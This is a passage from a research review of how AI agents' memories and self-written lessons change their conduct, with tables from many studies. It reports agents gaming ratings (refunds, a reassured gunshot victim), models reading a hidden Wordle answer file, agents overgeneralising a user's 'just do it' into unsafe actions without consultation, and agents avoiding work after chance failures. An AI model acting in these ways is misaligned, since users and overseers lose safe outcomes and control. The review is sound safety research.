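| Looks up external evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |
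| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Same model, repeated sampling | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Same model, adversarial prompt | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

GPT-5.4-nano's errors were fairly independent of the agent's, but it did harm because its verdicts were unrelated to the truth. GPT-5.4 shared more of the agent's errors and probably helped a little. Across the table, the gains follow accuracy more closely than independence. Accuracy and independence are also hard to separate, because both graders' errors are measured from the same true value, so the errors can be correlated even when the graders have nothing else in common.

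The checker that performed best had new evidence, which rereading could not supply. For factual questions, looking up the answer is also close to having the answer key, so the gain may be smaller on tasks with nothing to look up.

Research on checking outside agent memory also supports the independence claim. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. A checker's gain was the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from a different model family, and it fell as the two models' answers became more alike. Self-checking may also be weak because some newer models already check their work as they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass by the same model to find. Qwen3 models visibly checked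 their work in 96% of outputs.

However, a different model may make the same errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had judges compare responses that a model had improved with and without user feedback, in cases where the version with feedback should have won. Qwen3-8B, a small model, picked the right version of its own responses 67.6% of the time, while the much stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro did so 80.8% of the time. When a large model judged its own responses, it scored 54.4% and Gemini scored 54.6%, so an outside judge of similar ability was barely more accurate.

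Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, applied outside checking to the lessons agents store. Two models each attempt a task twice, a third compares the four transcripts and proposes lessons, and only lessons that both of the first two vote for are stored. Human annotators then looked for stored lessons that recommended or excused a mistake from the transcript. For example, a customer-service agent might try to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid, and conclude that it should retry the steps in another order.

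On a set of retail tasks, 22% of lessons were of this kind when a model reflected on its own single attempt, 16% with ReasoningBank and 5% with the voting system. The bad lessons affected behaviour. In selected cases where retrieval returned one, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs, compared with 30% when Zhu and colleagues removed the lesson and 20% when they corrected it. Voting rejected 88% of the wrong proposals, but also 18% of the correct ones.

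Much of the benefit didn't depend on using different models. On retail tasks, agents succeeded 82.9% of the time with lessons from self-reflection and 88.6% with the full system. When MiniMax-M2.1 filled every role, they succeeded 86.6% of the time. Four attempts give a model more to compare than one does, and in a fresh session the model at least has no earlier conclusion in its context to defend.

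Consistency checks can even make an agent's records less accurate. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep adding their conclusions to a store and never delete any. Most runs ended with a store that was either nearly clean or almost entirely false. When most records were already false, checking new entries for consistency reinforced that majority, and the false share reached 99.3% with every model. Labelling entries by source changed the outcome only if the labels correlated with whether the entries were true. Early checks helped more than the same number of later ones, because the first few steps largely determined how a run ended.

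*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson before storing it. The agent tries the lesson on the original kind of task, on similar-looking tasks where it shouldn't apply, and on tasks the agent has already solved, and keeps it only if the results support it. This replaces an opinion about the lesson with evidence of what it does, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result. If the trial measured only free disk space, deleting logs without permission would pass. For the operations agent, a useful checker would have to look up what the administrator allowed, because another model reading the same transcript would find the same successful disk check.

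### When the grade is someone's rating

Customer ratings come from outside the agent, but they measure whether the customer is pleased, and what pleases the customer isn't always what the business or even the customer needs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when an agent's record pairs past actions with ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. None of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response without the history. When the history was included, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did what had received good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

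Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment on 11 newer models. They also tried a prompt meant to counteract the effect. Averaged over the models, the percentages of unsafe responses were:

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
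| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The effect in service and medicine is far too large to be due to chance, though with only ten cases per scenario, a single case moves a model's score by 10 points. Sales is weaker evidence because nearly half of the responses were unsafe before memory was added. That baseline also conflicts with the zero in the first study. The replication isn't fully independent, because the two teams share several members and both used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge.

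Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a clear exception to the averages. It gave no unsafe response in any scenario, with or without memory, so a history of ratings doesn't necessarily lead a model to pursue high ones. The prompt telling models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves was unreliable. It had cut unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% in the first study. In the second, it cut GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100% to zero, but the model's rate in service stayed at 100%, and two models did worse in sales with the prompt than without it.

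Researchers wrote all of these histories, but Shao and colleagues also ran a service agent that built its own. The agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

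This was a small test of one agent, and Nakayashiki's experiment found no such harm from lessons about lucky successes. Still, the test shows that the change need not be gradual, since no drift had appeared by round 50.

An agent can learn to pursue ratings from a record like this, even though nobody asks it to. Each entry contains the action and the rating, but often not the reason for the rating or the cost to anyone else. A refund for a broken kettle and a refund that placated an unreasonable customer both appear as "refund, five stars". The model looks for what the best-rated episodes have in common, finds refunds, and offers one. The customer is pleased and gives five stars, which adds another highly rated refund to the record.

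The operations agent could learn to skip permission in the same way if staff rated every request. They might give three stars to jobs that waited a day for the administrator's approval and five to jobs the agent did at once. After a few months, most of its best-rated episodes would be ones in which it hadn't asked.

*TAME* (2026) points out that ordinary tasks, in which no one requests anything improper, also contain shortcuts that raise the measured success rate but are unreliable or unsafe. A system that updates its memory based on task success keeps these shortcuts, and their high scores make it more likely to retrieve them later.

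*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in context and the answer hidden in a file they could find. Three models sometimes read the file, and once one had done so, it almost always did so again. This is partly a selection effect, because the runs that include a first offence are the ones in which the model was most inclined to cheat. The model also knew by then where the file was. Storing only the games the models won, instead of the full history, might strengthen the habit, but the experiment didn't test that.

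Safety can also decline when the stored material has nothing to do with ratings. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of software repair, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate was 54.4%, down from 99.4% without memory. The strategies may have taught it to persist with any coding task, but a similar amount of irrelevant text might also have lowered refusals, since the only comparison was with no memory.

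### Bias passed on from an evaluator

If a biased evaluator chooses what goes into a record, its bias could reach agents that it never judged. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested this with two biases, a preference for long answers and a preference for phrases such as "studies show". For each task, a model wrote four answers, and the evaluator's favourite went into the record. A second agent then worked from either this record or one filled by an unbiased evaluator. Liu measured the difference between the evaluator's scores for the two sets of answers.

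| Evaluator's preference | Model | How the store kept answers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | DeepSeek V4-Chat | In full | 13.18 |
| Long answers | DeepSeek V4-Chat | As summaries | 2.03 |
| Long answers | DeepSeek V4-Pro | In full | 0.00 |
| Long answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run) | In full | 0.00 |
| Appeals to authority | Five set-ups, 15 runs | Varied | 0.00 |

So the bias spread in one of the three models. Summarising removed most of it, presumably because a summary of a long answer is short. The paper's abstract also gives a distance of 11.45 for appeals to authority, but this figure came from a single run that Liu couldn't replicate.

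Even the positive result is hard to interpret. The stored answers averaged 298 words with the biased evaluator and 290 with the unbiased one, a very small difference to have such an effect. The distance also has no sign, so it shows that the second agent's answers changed but not whether they got longer. The zeros may be less reassuring than they look, because Liu reports that in some of the authority runs the evaluator scored all the candidate answers about the same, so those runs may have had little bias to pass on.

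### Which way the record leans

A record of apparent successes pushes an agent towards whatever its grader wrongly rewards. The service agent was pushed towards refunds. An agent that answers factual questions is pushed towards the model's own misconceptions, which don't lead to any particular way of behaving. Two agents with the same starting model but different graders could move in opposite directions, one becoming reckless because its users reward speed and the other timid because its users punish every surprise.

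Agents that share a grader are more likely to err in the same direction. Asadolahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the errors of the two strongest GPT-5.4 graders, so even switching between related models may not change that direction much. A company that runs a thousand copies of one self-grading agent shouldn't expect their mistakes to cancel out.

Models that grade their own work from transcripts may also share a tendency to favour finishing the job over asking first, across many kinds of work. A transcript usually shows whether the job got done, but it often doesn't show whether someone would have objected or whether the work harmed people outside the conversation. The benefit of skipping a question is therefore easier to detect than the harm. This is an inference from what transcripts show, and none of these experiments measured the tendency across different agents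 and tasks.

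## Keeping failures and grievances

Records of failure could push an agent the other way, towards doing less. Suppose the operations agent tries to restart the mail server and fails because of a brief network fault. The agent might write that it should stop restarting the server itself. This is a lesson, which affects how it does the task next time. Or it might write that the network team ruined the restart and can't be relied on. This is a grievance, which blames a person, a user or another agent and affects later dealings with them. Researchers have tested lessons from failure directly, but most of the evidence on grievances comes from experiments on related questions.

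### Lessons from bad luck

A good decision can fail by chance, and a lesson from that failure may steer the agent away from the good decision. Nakayashiki designed the two-tool experiment described earlier to isolate this case. Each of its 256 worlds was a routine job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, with a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%, and both cost the same. The experiment assigned the outcome of each scripted run, and every assigned failure was a temporary error.

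A single failure shouldn't change the choice of tool in one of the paper's sample logs. The better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate to 83.8% (202 of 241), and it would take 95 failures in a row to bring that rate below the worse tool's.

Eleven models wrote the lessons, using the instructions from ReasoningBank. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before making any of the calls, so the results can't have influenced the choice of measure. The percentages of sessions that chose the worse tool, averaged over the models, were:

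| Last run | With an irrelevant note | With the lesson from that run | With a lesson from the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed by chance | 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Worse tool failed | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

After a chance failure, the lesson raised the rate from 0.4% to 11.6%, an effect of 11.2 percentage points on the main measure (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). After a lucky success, the effect was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. In every session, the agent had the full log and the outcome of the last run, so the lesson gave it no new observation about either tool.

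The second row shows that the lesson mattered only in combination with a fresh failure. When the better tool had just succeeded, agents with a lesson from a failure chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

The result for lucky successes is less general than it looks. The evidence in the log favoured the better tool, so the agent had good reason to ignore a lesson that recommended the worse one. A customer-service agent that learns to give refunds has no such log.

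### How the lesson changed the choice

In one world, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196. After a chance failure of the better tool, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one tool fails, an agent should try the other in the same run. The advice was sensible, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool, citing the earlier failure and the stored guidance.

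The mistake can arise when a model writes a lesson that turns bad luck into advice against a tool, or when a model reads a lesson and follows a recovery step outside the situation it was meant for. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because each model read only its own lessons. The wording of a lesson also predicted its effect poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures, yet its sessions never chose that tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons, and its sessions chose it 10.5% of the time.

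The instructions may be partly responsible. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures, and the one for failures asks the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time. This presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two changes. One added a short passage telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used a single instruction for both outcomes and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The percentages of sessions that chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one were:

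| Model | Original instruction | Single instruction | Judge the decision | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 6.6 | 33.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
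| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The first six models showed a clear effect. For the other five, the estimated effect was below 10 points, and three of those five never made the mistake. The average therefore describes few of the models well.

The single instruction helped most on average, but it changed two things, so it isn't clear whether the neutral wording or the option of changing nothing was responsible. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Both might also stop an agent from learning when a tool really has broken. The experiment didn't test this because every failure in it was temporary.

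Stating in the log that failures are independent, one-off events may also help. Half of the worlds had such a sentence in the log, and the effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 in the rest. Without the sentence, a recent failure could mean that the tool is down, so switching isn't clearly a mistake, and only the 4.2 points are clear errors. Still, sessions with an irrelevant note faced the same uncertainty and hardly ever switched.

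Some sessions received a planted note with an instruction to use the worse tool on every run and no reason for doing so. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times. Both still followed misleading lessons they had written themselves, so a safety test that used only planted instructions would have missed the problem.

The experiment's main gap is that it had no control in which the note recorded the failure without giving advice. A second mention of the failure might have been enough to cause the switch, in which case the lesson itself had little effect. The agents also only named a tool without running it, and each had a reliable log, which deployed agents often lack. An agent without one might follow a bad lesson more readily.

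### From failed attempts to avoidance

With two tools and a good log, this bias does limited damage. If the better tool fails in 15% of runs and 11.6% of those failures make the agent switch, it switches after 1.7% of runs. In the experiment, the agent returned to the better tool in more than 99% of sessions that followed a run with the worse one. It would therefore use the worse tool in about 1.7% of its runs.

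The outcome is different if the alternative is to do nothing. Suppose the operations agent can restart a stuck service or leave it to the staff. Suppose also that restarts fail by chance 15% of the time, and that each failure has an 11.6% chance of making the agent give up restarts for good. After 40 restarts, the share of agents that have given up is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15 \times 0.116)^{40} = 0.50$$

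The 11.6% comes from a choice between tools, so this is only an illustration. Leaving a job to the staff rarely looks like a failure in the agent's transcript, so the agent has no reason to write a lesson against it. Once the agent stops restarting services, it gets no further successes that could correct the note. Chance failures would then push every such agent toward leaving jobs to the staff.

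The assumption that the agent gives up for good is the weakest part. In the experiment, lessons from failure had almost no effect after a success, so an agent that keeps trying would probably recover. Avoidance would last only if the agent stopped trying before its next success.

Whether lessons from failure make an agent more or less cautious depends on which actions fail visibly, because each lesson steers the agent away from whatever it tried last. If the operations agent asks the administrator for permission, gets no reply for two days and misses a deadline, it may conclude that it shouldn't have waited.

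### Storing successes, failures or both

An agent that stored only its successes would avoid bad lessons from failure but lose useful information. ReasoningBank did better on shopping tasks when it stored failures as well as successes. Other studies that compared the two kinds of store directly found mixed results.

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, had agents carry out simulated science experiments, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity. The agents wrote reflections after failures, after completing part of a task, or both. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, gave agents a mixture of questions with and without answers. Their score gives 70% of the weight to correct answers and 30% to suitable responses, such as declining,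 when no answer exists. The scores, each out of 100, were:

| Study and form of note | Model | No notes | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippmann and colleagues, reflections | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 25.8 | 24.6 | 32.5 |
| | Mistral Large 2 | 24.8 | 32.4 | 31.1 | 44.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 36.0 | 42.3 | 44.9 | 54.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, shortened transcripts | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
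| | Qwen3-235B | 42.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Tan and colleagues, one-sentence principles | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 42.0 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 42.0 |

On the science tasks, agents that stored only reflections on success did about as well as agents that stored only reflections on failure, and agents that stored both did much better. Part of that gain may come from having more reflections. Lippmann and colleagues conclude that reflections on success help less than reflections on failure, but this was true only of GPT-4o.

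They also noticed that on one genetics task, an agent that reflected only on failures began well and then seemed to get stuck at its first error. They suggest it got stuck because it had no record of what had worked, and call the problem "tilt". If they're right, this is a form of avoidance, but they didn't test the explanation.

In the other study, whether it was better to store successes or failures depended on the form of the note. Shortened transcripts worked best when they came from successes, while one-sentence principles did better with failures than with successes. This fits the finding that agents imitate stored examples. A transcript of a failed attempt gives the agent a bad example to copy, while a principle can describe what to avoid. Qwen3-235B scored lower with a store of failures, in either form, than with no memory.

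In tests by Tan and colleagues, memory also made agents more cautious. Averaged over four existing memory systems, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of suitable responses to unanswerable questions by 11.3 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by 2.1 points. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was 2.9 points and the loss was almost as large, at 2.5. But not all of these memories came from failures, so failures may not have caused the added caution.

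*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found a clearer advantage for failures. On two benchmarks, failed runs alone were more useful than successful runs alone, and both together were best. But when the agent stored only the insights it had drawn, memory from failed runs alone also caused the highest rate of regressions, 9.3% on one benchmark and 9.4% on the other. The paper recommends keeping each lesson with the evidence behind it, so that the agent can check the lesson before reusing it. For the operations agent, this would mean storing the network error message with the advice against restarts.

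Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, labelled each lesson as something to do or something to avoid. An agent built on GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points lower on customer-service tasks when it stored only things to avoid than when it stored both. Across all tasks, the difference was within the noise. The researchers tested seven variants on several groups of tasks, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

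Their system also counts how often success or failure follows the use of each lesson, and it can drop lessons with poor results. This should remove lessons that make the agent fail, but it might not remove those that make the agent leave work to others if the system counts a job handed over as a success.

Sorting whole runs into successes and failures is crude because, as *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out, a successful run can contain mistakes worth avoiding and a failed one can contain steps worth repeating. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' ability to learn from their own failures wasn't consistent across environments.

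These comparisons measure how well agents do their tasks, not how willing they are to try. To detect avoidance, researchers would have to count the jobs that an agent could have done but declined or handed over.

### Who gets the blame

A grievance can affect an agent's conduct only if the agent blames someone, writes the blame down, retrieves the note when it deals with them again, and treats them differently as a result. The most direct evidence is for the first step, blaming someone.

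People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They used 200 accounts of failures with deliberately unclear causes. Half involved an agent and a user, and half involved one agent that planned and another that carried out the plan. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause. The percentages of failures that models blamed on an external cause, calculated from the published results, were:

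| Model | With a user: own work | With a user: outside reviewer | Two agents: own work | Two agents: outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 | 57 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 63 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 4 | 61 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 8 | 68 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 39 |

Every model found more external causes when it judged the work as its own. This bias is consistent, and an agent that writes notes about its own runs is also judging its own work. The accounts had no right answer, so the experiment can't show which of the two judgements was closer to the truth.

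GPT-5.1 almost never blamed the user for a failure, but it blamed something outside itself for more than half of the failures between agents. If notes follow the same pattern, agents are more likely to form grievances against other agents than against people. These figures overstate how often GPT-5.1 blamed anyone in particular, because external causes include poor data and technical limits.

A model that blames itself for every dispute with a user would distort its records in a different way. If the head of billing gives the operations agent the wrong server name and then complains about the restart, the agent may record the mistake as its own. It would then have a lesson from failure instead of a grievance, and might learn to give way to people who complain.

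Training can reduce the bias. Li and colleagues trained a small model to write down a first explanation for a failure, argue against it and then settle on a cause supported by the evidence. They tested it on financial questions where the cause of the agent's failure was known to be either missing documents or bad reasoning. The trained model identified the cause 71.2% of the time. In 5.4% of cases, it blamed circumstances when it took the role of the agent but blamed the agent when it took the role of a reviewer. A larger model that they only prompted to take both roles identified the cause 52.9% of the time and shifted blame in this way in 13.5% of cases.

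Blame may also depend on who the other person is. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to explain the successes and failures of people whose names suggested different genders, races, religions and nationalities. The models tended to give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. If agents wrote such judgements into their notes, copies of the same model would tend to err against the same people. This is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't involve memory.

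### Meeting the same party again

The best evidence that remembering a wrong affects how agents later treat each other comes from repeated games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four games in which players do better in the long run by cooperating, but each can gain by exploiting the others. A match lasted up to 500 rounds, and the players could see between 0 and 80 earlier rounds. Seven models played each game, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In one game about trust, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

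Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history mattered, and not just its length, by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. This restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models they tested. They also paired players that could see 80 rounds, which they call "grudge-holders", with players that could see two. The grudge-holders cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

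"Grudge" may be the wrong word, though, because the models seem to have planned less for a shared future rather than become more hostile. In their written reasoning, words about trust and continued cooperation were rarer with a long history than with a short one, while words about betrayal and risk were about as common.

Long histories also made some results less predictable. In a game about contributing to a common fund, longer histories lowered Llama-4-Scout's average cooperation from 82.6% to 45.8% and raised the standard deviation between runs from 0.2 to 24.0 points. A few early defections could determine how the rest of a match went, so chance had a larger effect.

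These players read an accurate list of moves and wrote no notes, so nothing distorted the record. An agent's own note might make retaliation more likely by reducing 80 mixed rounds to a statement that the other player can't be trusted, or less likely by leaving out old defections. One result suggests that writing carries some risk. In one game with an 80-round history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it didn't write out its reasoning, but its cooperation rate fell to 6.9% when it did. Liu and colleagues observe that the reasoning often lists past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify. A written reflection on a conflict could have a similar effect.

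*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) placed agents in small societies with arbitrary group labels and let them share points for ten rounds. When one member behaved badly, the other agents gave fewer points to that member but not to the rest of the group, which suggests that agents can keep a grievance confined to the offender. But they also favoured strangers who had the right label, so they didn't always apply what they learned about individuals only to those individuals. After bad behaviour, a public reprimand from the group repaired the damage better than an apology or repayment.

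Ten rounds is short compared with months of shared work. *From Apology to Action* (2026) also studies apologies and compensation between agents, but its agents see at most one earlier round, so it can't show how long a grievance lasts.

### What happens if bad memories count for more

A memory system can also favour grievances by design. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe an exercise based on the simulated town from *Generative Agents*. Two baristas with the same personality work under a moody and sometimes confrontational manager. One barista retrieves memories in the usual way, by recency, relevance and importance. The other has a fourth term, $V$, for the emotional strength of the memory:

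$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{relevance} + \text{importance} + V$$

$V$ runs from 0 to 1 for pleasant memories and from 0 to 1.5 for unpleasant ones. If relevance and importance are equal, an old insult at full strength (recency 0, $V$ 1.5) scores half a point higher than a neutral remark from a moment ago (recency 1, $V$ 0). An old compliment at full strength would only tie with the remark.

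The textbook describes the effects on behaviour as measurable but gives no figures. The designers added the bias themselves, so the exercise shows what such a bias could do but doesn't show that agents develop it on their own. Still, a builder could introduce a similar bias by accident. If the model rates conflicts as more important than routine cooperation, the usual retrieval formula will retrieve conflicts more often.

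Reflection might weaken a bad memory instead of strengthening it. *PsychoAgent* (2026) includes a simulated family quarrel in which a prompt to reflect lowered the weight of one character's negative memories from 0.88 to 0.52. The weight of the other character's negative memories barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.64. This is a single illustrative story, so it doesn't show which result is typical.

### The missing links

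Researchers have done far less testing of how agents accumulate grievances than of how they keep lessons from failure. The experiments on blame didn't include a later meeting between the same parties, and the games did but gave agents no notes to keep. In the café, the designers chose how much weight to give bad memories. None of these studies followed an agent as it went through a conflict, wrote its own note about it, and dealt with the same person again.

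It is unclear how often agents write blame into their notes, whether blame from a second conflict adds to blame from the first or replaces it, and how much good behaviour it takes to outweigh an old complaint. Agents may be slow to correct old complaints, because an agent that avoids someone sees less of their good behaviour, just as an agent that avoids restarts never sees one succeed.

A direct test could start with transcripts of a dispute in which the facts are known. One group of agents would write their own notes, and another would receive a plain record of the same events, such as "the head of billing complained on 9 May about a restart without warning". Fresh sessions would then handle an unrelated request from the person in the dispute and an identical request from a stranger. If the agents' own notes led to worse treatment than the plain record did, the cause would be how the agents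 wrote them. Worse treatment of that person alone would suggest a belief about them. If strangers were also treated worse, even after the note was corrected, that would be evidence of a change in values.

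## Turning a few episodes into a standing rule

Suppose the operations agent deletes old logs on the test server three times without trouble, then writes "deleting old logs is safe". Three successes are thin support for that rule. If each deletion has an independent probability $p$ of going wrong, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

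$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence, three successes in three tries ($n = 3$) are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The limit falls to 26% after 10 straight successes and to about 10% after 30. It takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

The formula also requires the next deletion to resemble the earlier ones. All three were on the test server, so the agent can't use them to put an upper limit on the failure rate on the live server, and even a thousand more deletions on the test server wouldn't help.

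*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how a single failed or misread run can become a lasting rule. The rule reads like a confident generalization, so the agent treats it as established fact in later sessions. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a manual inspection of how agents turned failed runs into stored lessons. In one category of error, the agent drops a lesson's conditions or adds unwarranted certainty when writing it down.

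### Scope, writing and reading

A rule that covers too much is wrong about its scope, the set of situations to which a preference, permission or procedure properly applies. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, make this precise. Let $H$ be the history of an interaction and $m$ the memory that the agent keeps of it. Then:

- $\text{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the history justifies using what the agent learned.
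- $\text{sc}(m)$ is the set of situations that the memory covers as written.
- $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ is the set of situations in which the agent $\pi$ actually acts on the memory.

An agent overgeneralizes in writing when its memory covers situations that the history doesn't justify:

$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose the agent acts on the memory without justification in a situation $x$, so $x$ is in $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ but not in $\text{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\text{sc}(m)$, the agent has followed an overbroad note; otherwise, it has overgeneralized when reading the note.

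The operations agent could make either mistake with the 3 March permission. It might write "no need to ask before deleting old logs" and later follow that note on the live server. Or it might keep the words "test server" in the entry and delete the live server's logs anyway.

A minimal example shows why one missing condition matters. Suppose that acting directly is right in the context $c_0$ and harmful everywhere else. A note can keep the context or drop it:

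$$m_{\text{full}} = (\text{act},\ c_0) \qquad\qquad m_{\text{gist}} = (\text{act},\ \cdot)$$

An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with $m_{\text{full}}$, but with $m_{\text{gist}}$ it does harm whenever a task falls outside $c_0$, which happens with probability $P(x \neq c_0)$. If 30% of requests to free disk space concern servers other than the test server, the operations agent would delete logs without permission in 30% of cases. Deleting logs would still be right on the test server, so repeating it there wouldn't expose the error.

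A raw transcript is the history itself, so $\text{sc}(m) = \text{sc}(H)$ and any unwarranted action it leads to must come from how the agent reads it. This makes transcripts a useful comparison for notes. The definitions are harder to apply than they look, though, because someone has to decide what a history justifies. For example, a user who tells an agent "you don't need to keep asking me" may well intend that to cover more than the current task.

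### Permissions from minor chores

Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, an agent had a scripted, harmless interaction and wrote a note about it. A fresh session of the same model then received the note and a new task on which the right behaviour didn't depend on memory. Other sessions received the raw transcript instead of the note, or neither.

The first experiment was about permission. The agent did one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six versions of "just do it, you don't need to confirm with me". Each model went through all 120 combinations of chore and reply.

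A model rated the stakes of the later scenarios at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 scenarios, half from coding and half from everyday life, the agent could find a reason to consult the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal the problem. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without consulting the user or running the check. For these tasks, the agent had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

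Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of scenarios. All five Claude models faced the 200 scenarios in which the agent should have consulted the user. Their percentages of unsafe actions, averaged over coding and everyday life, were:

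| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

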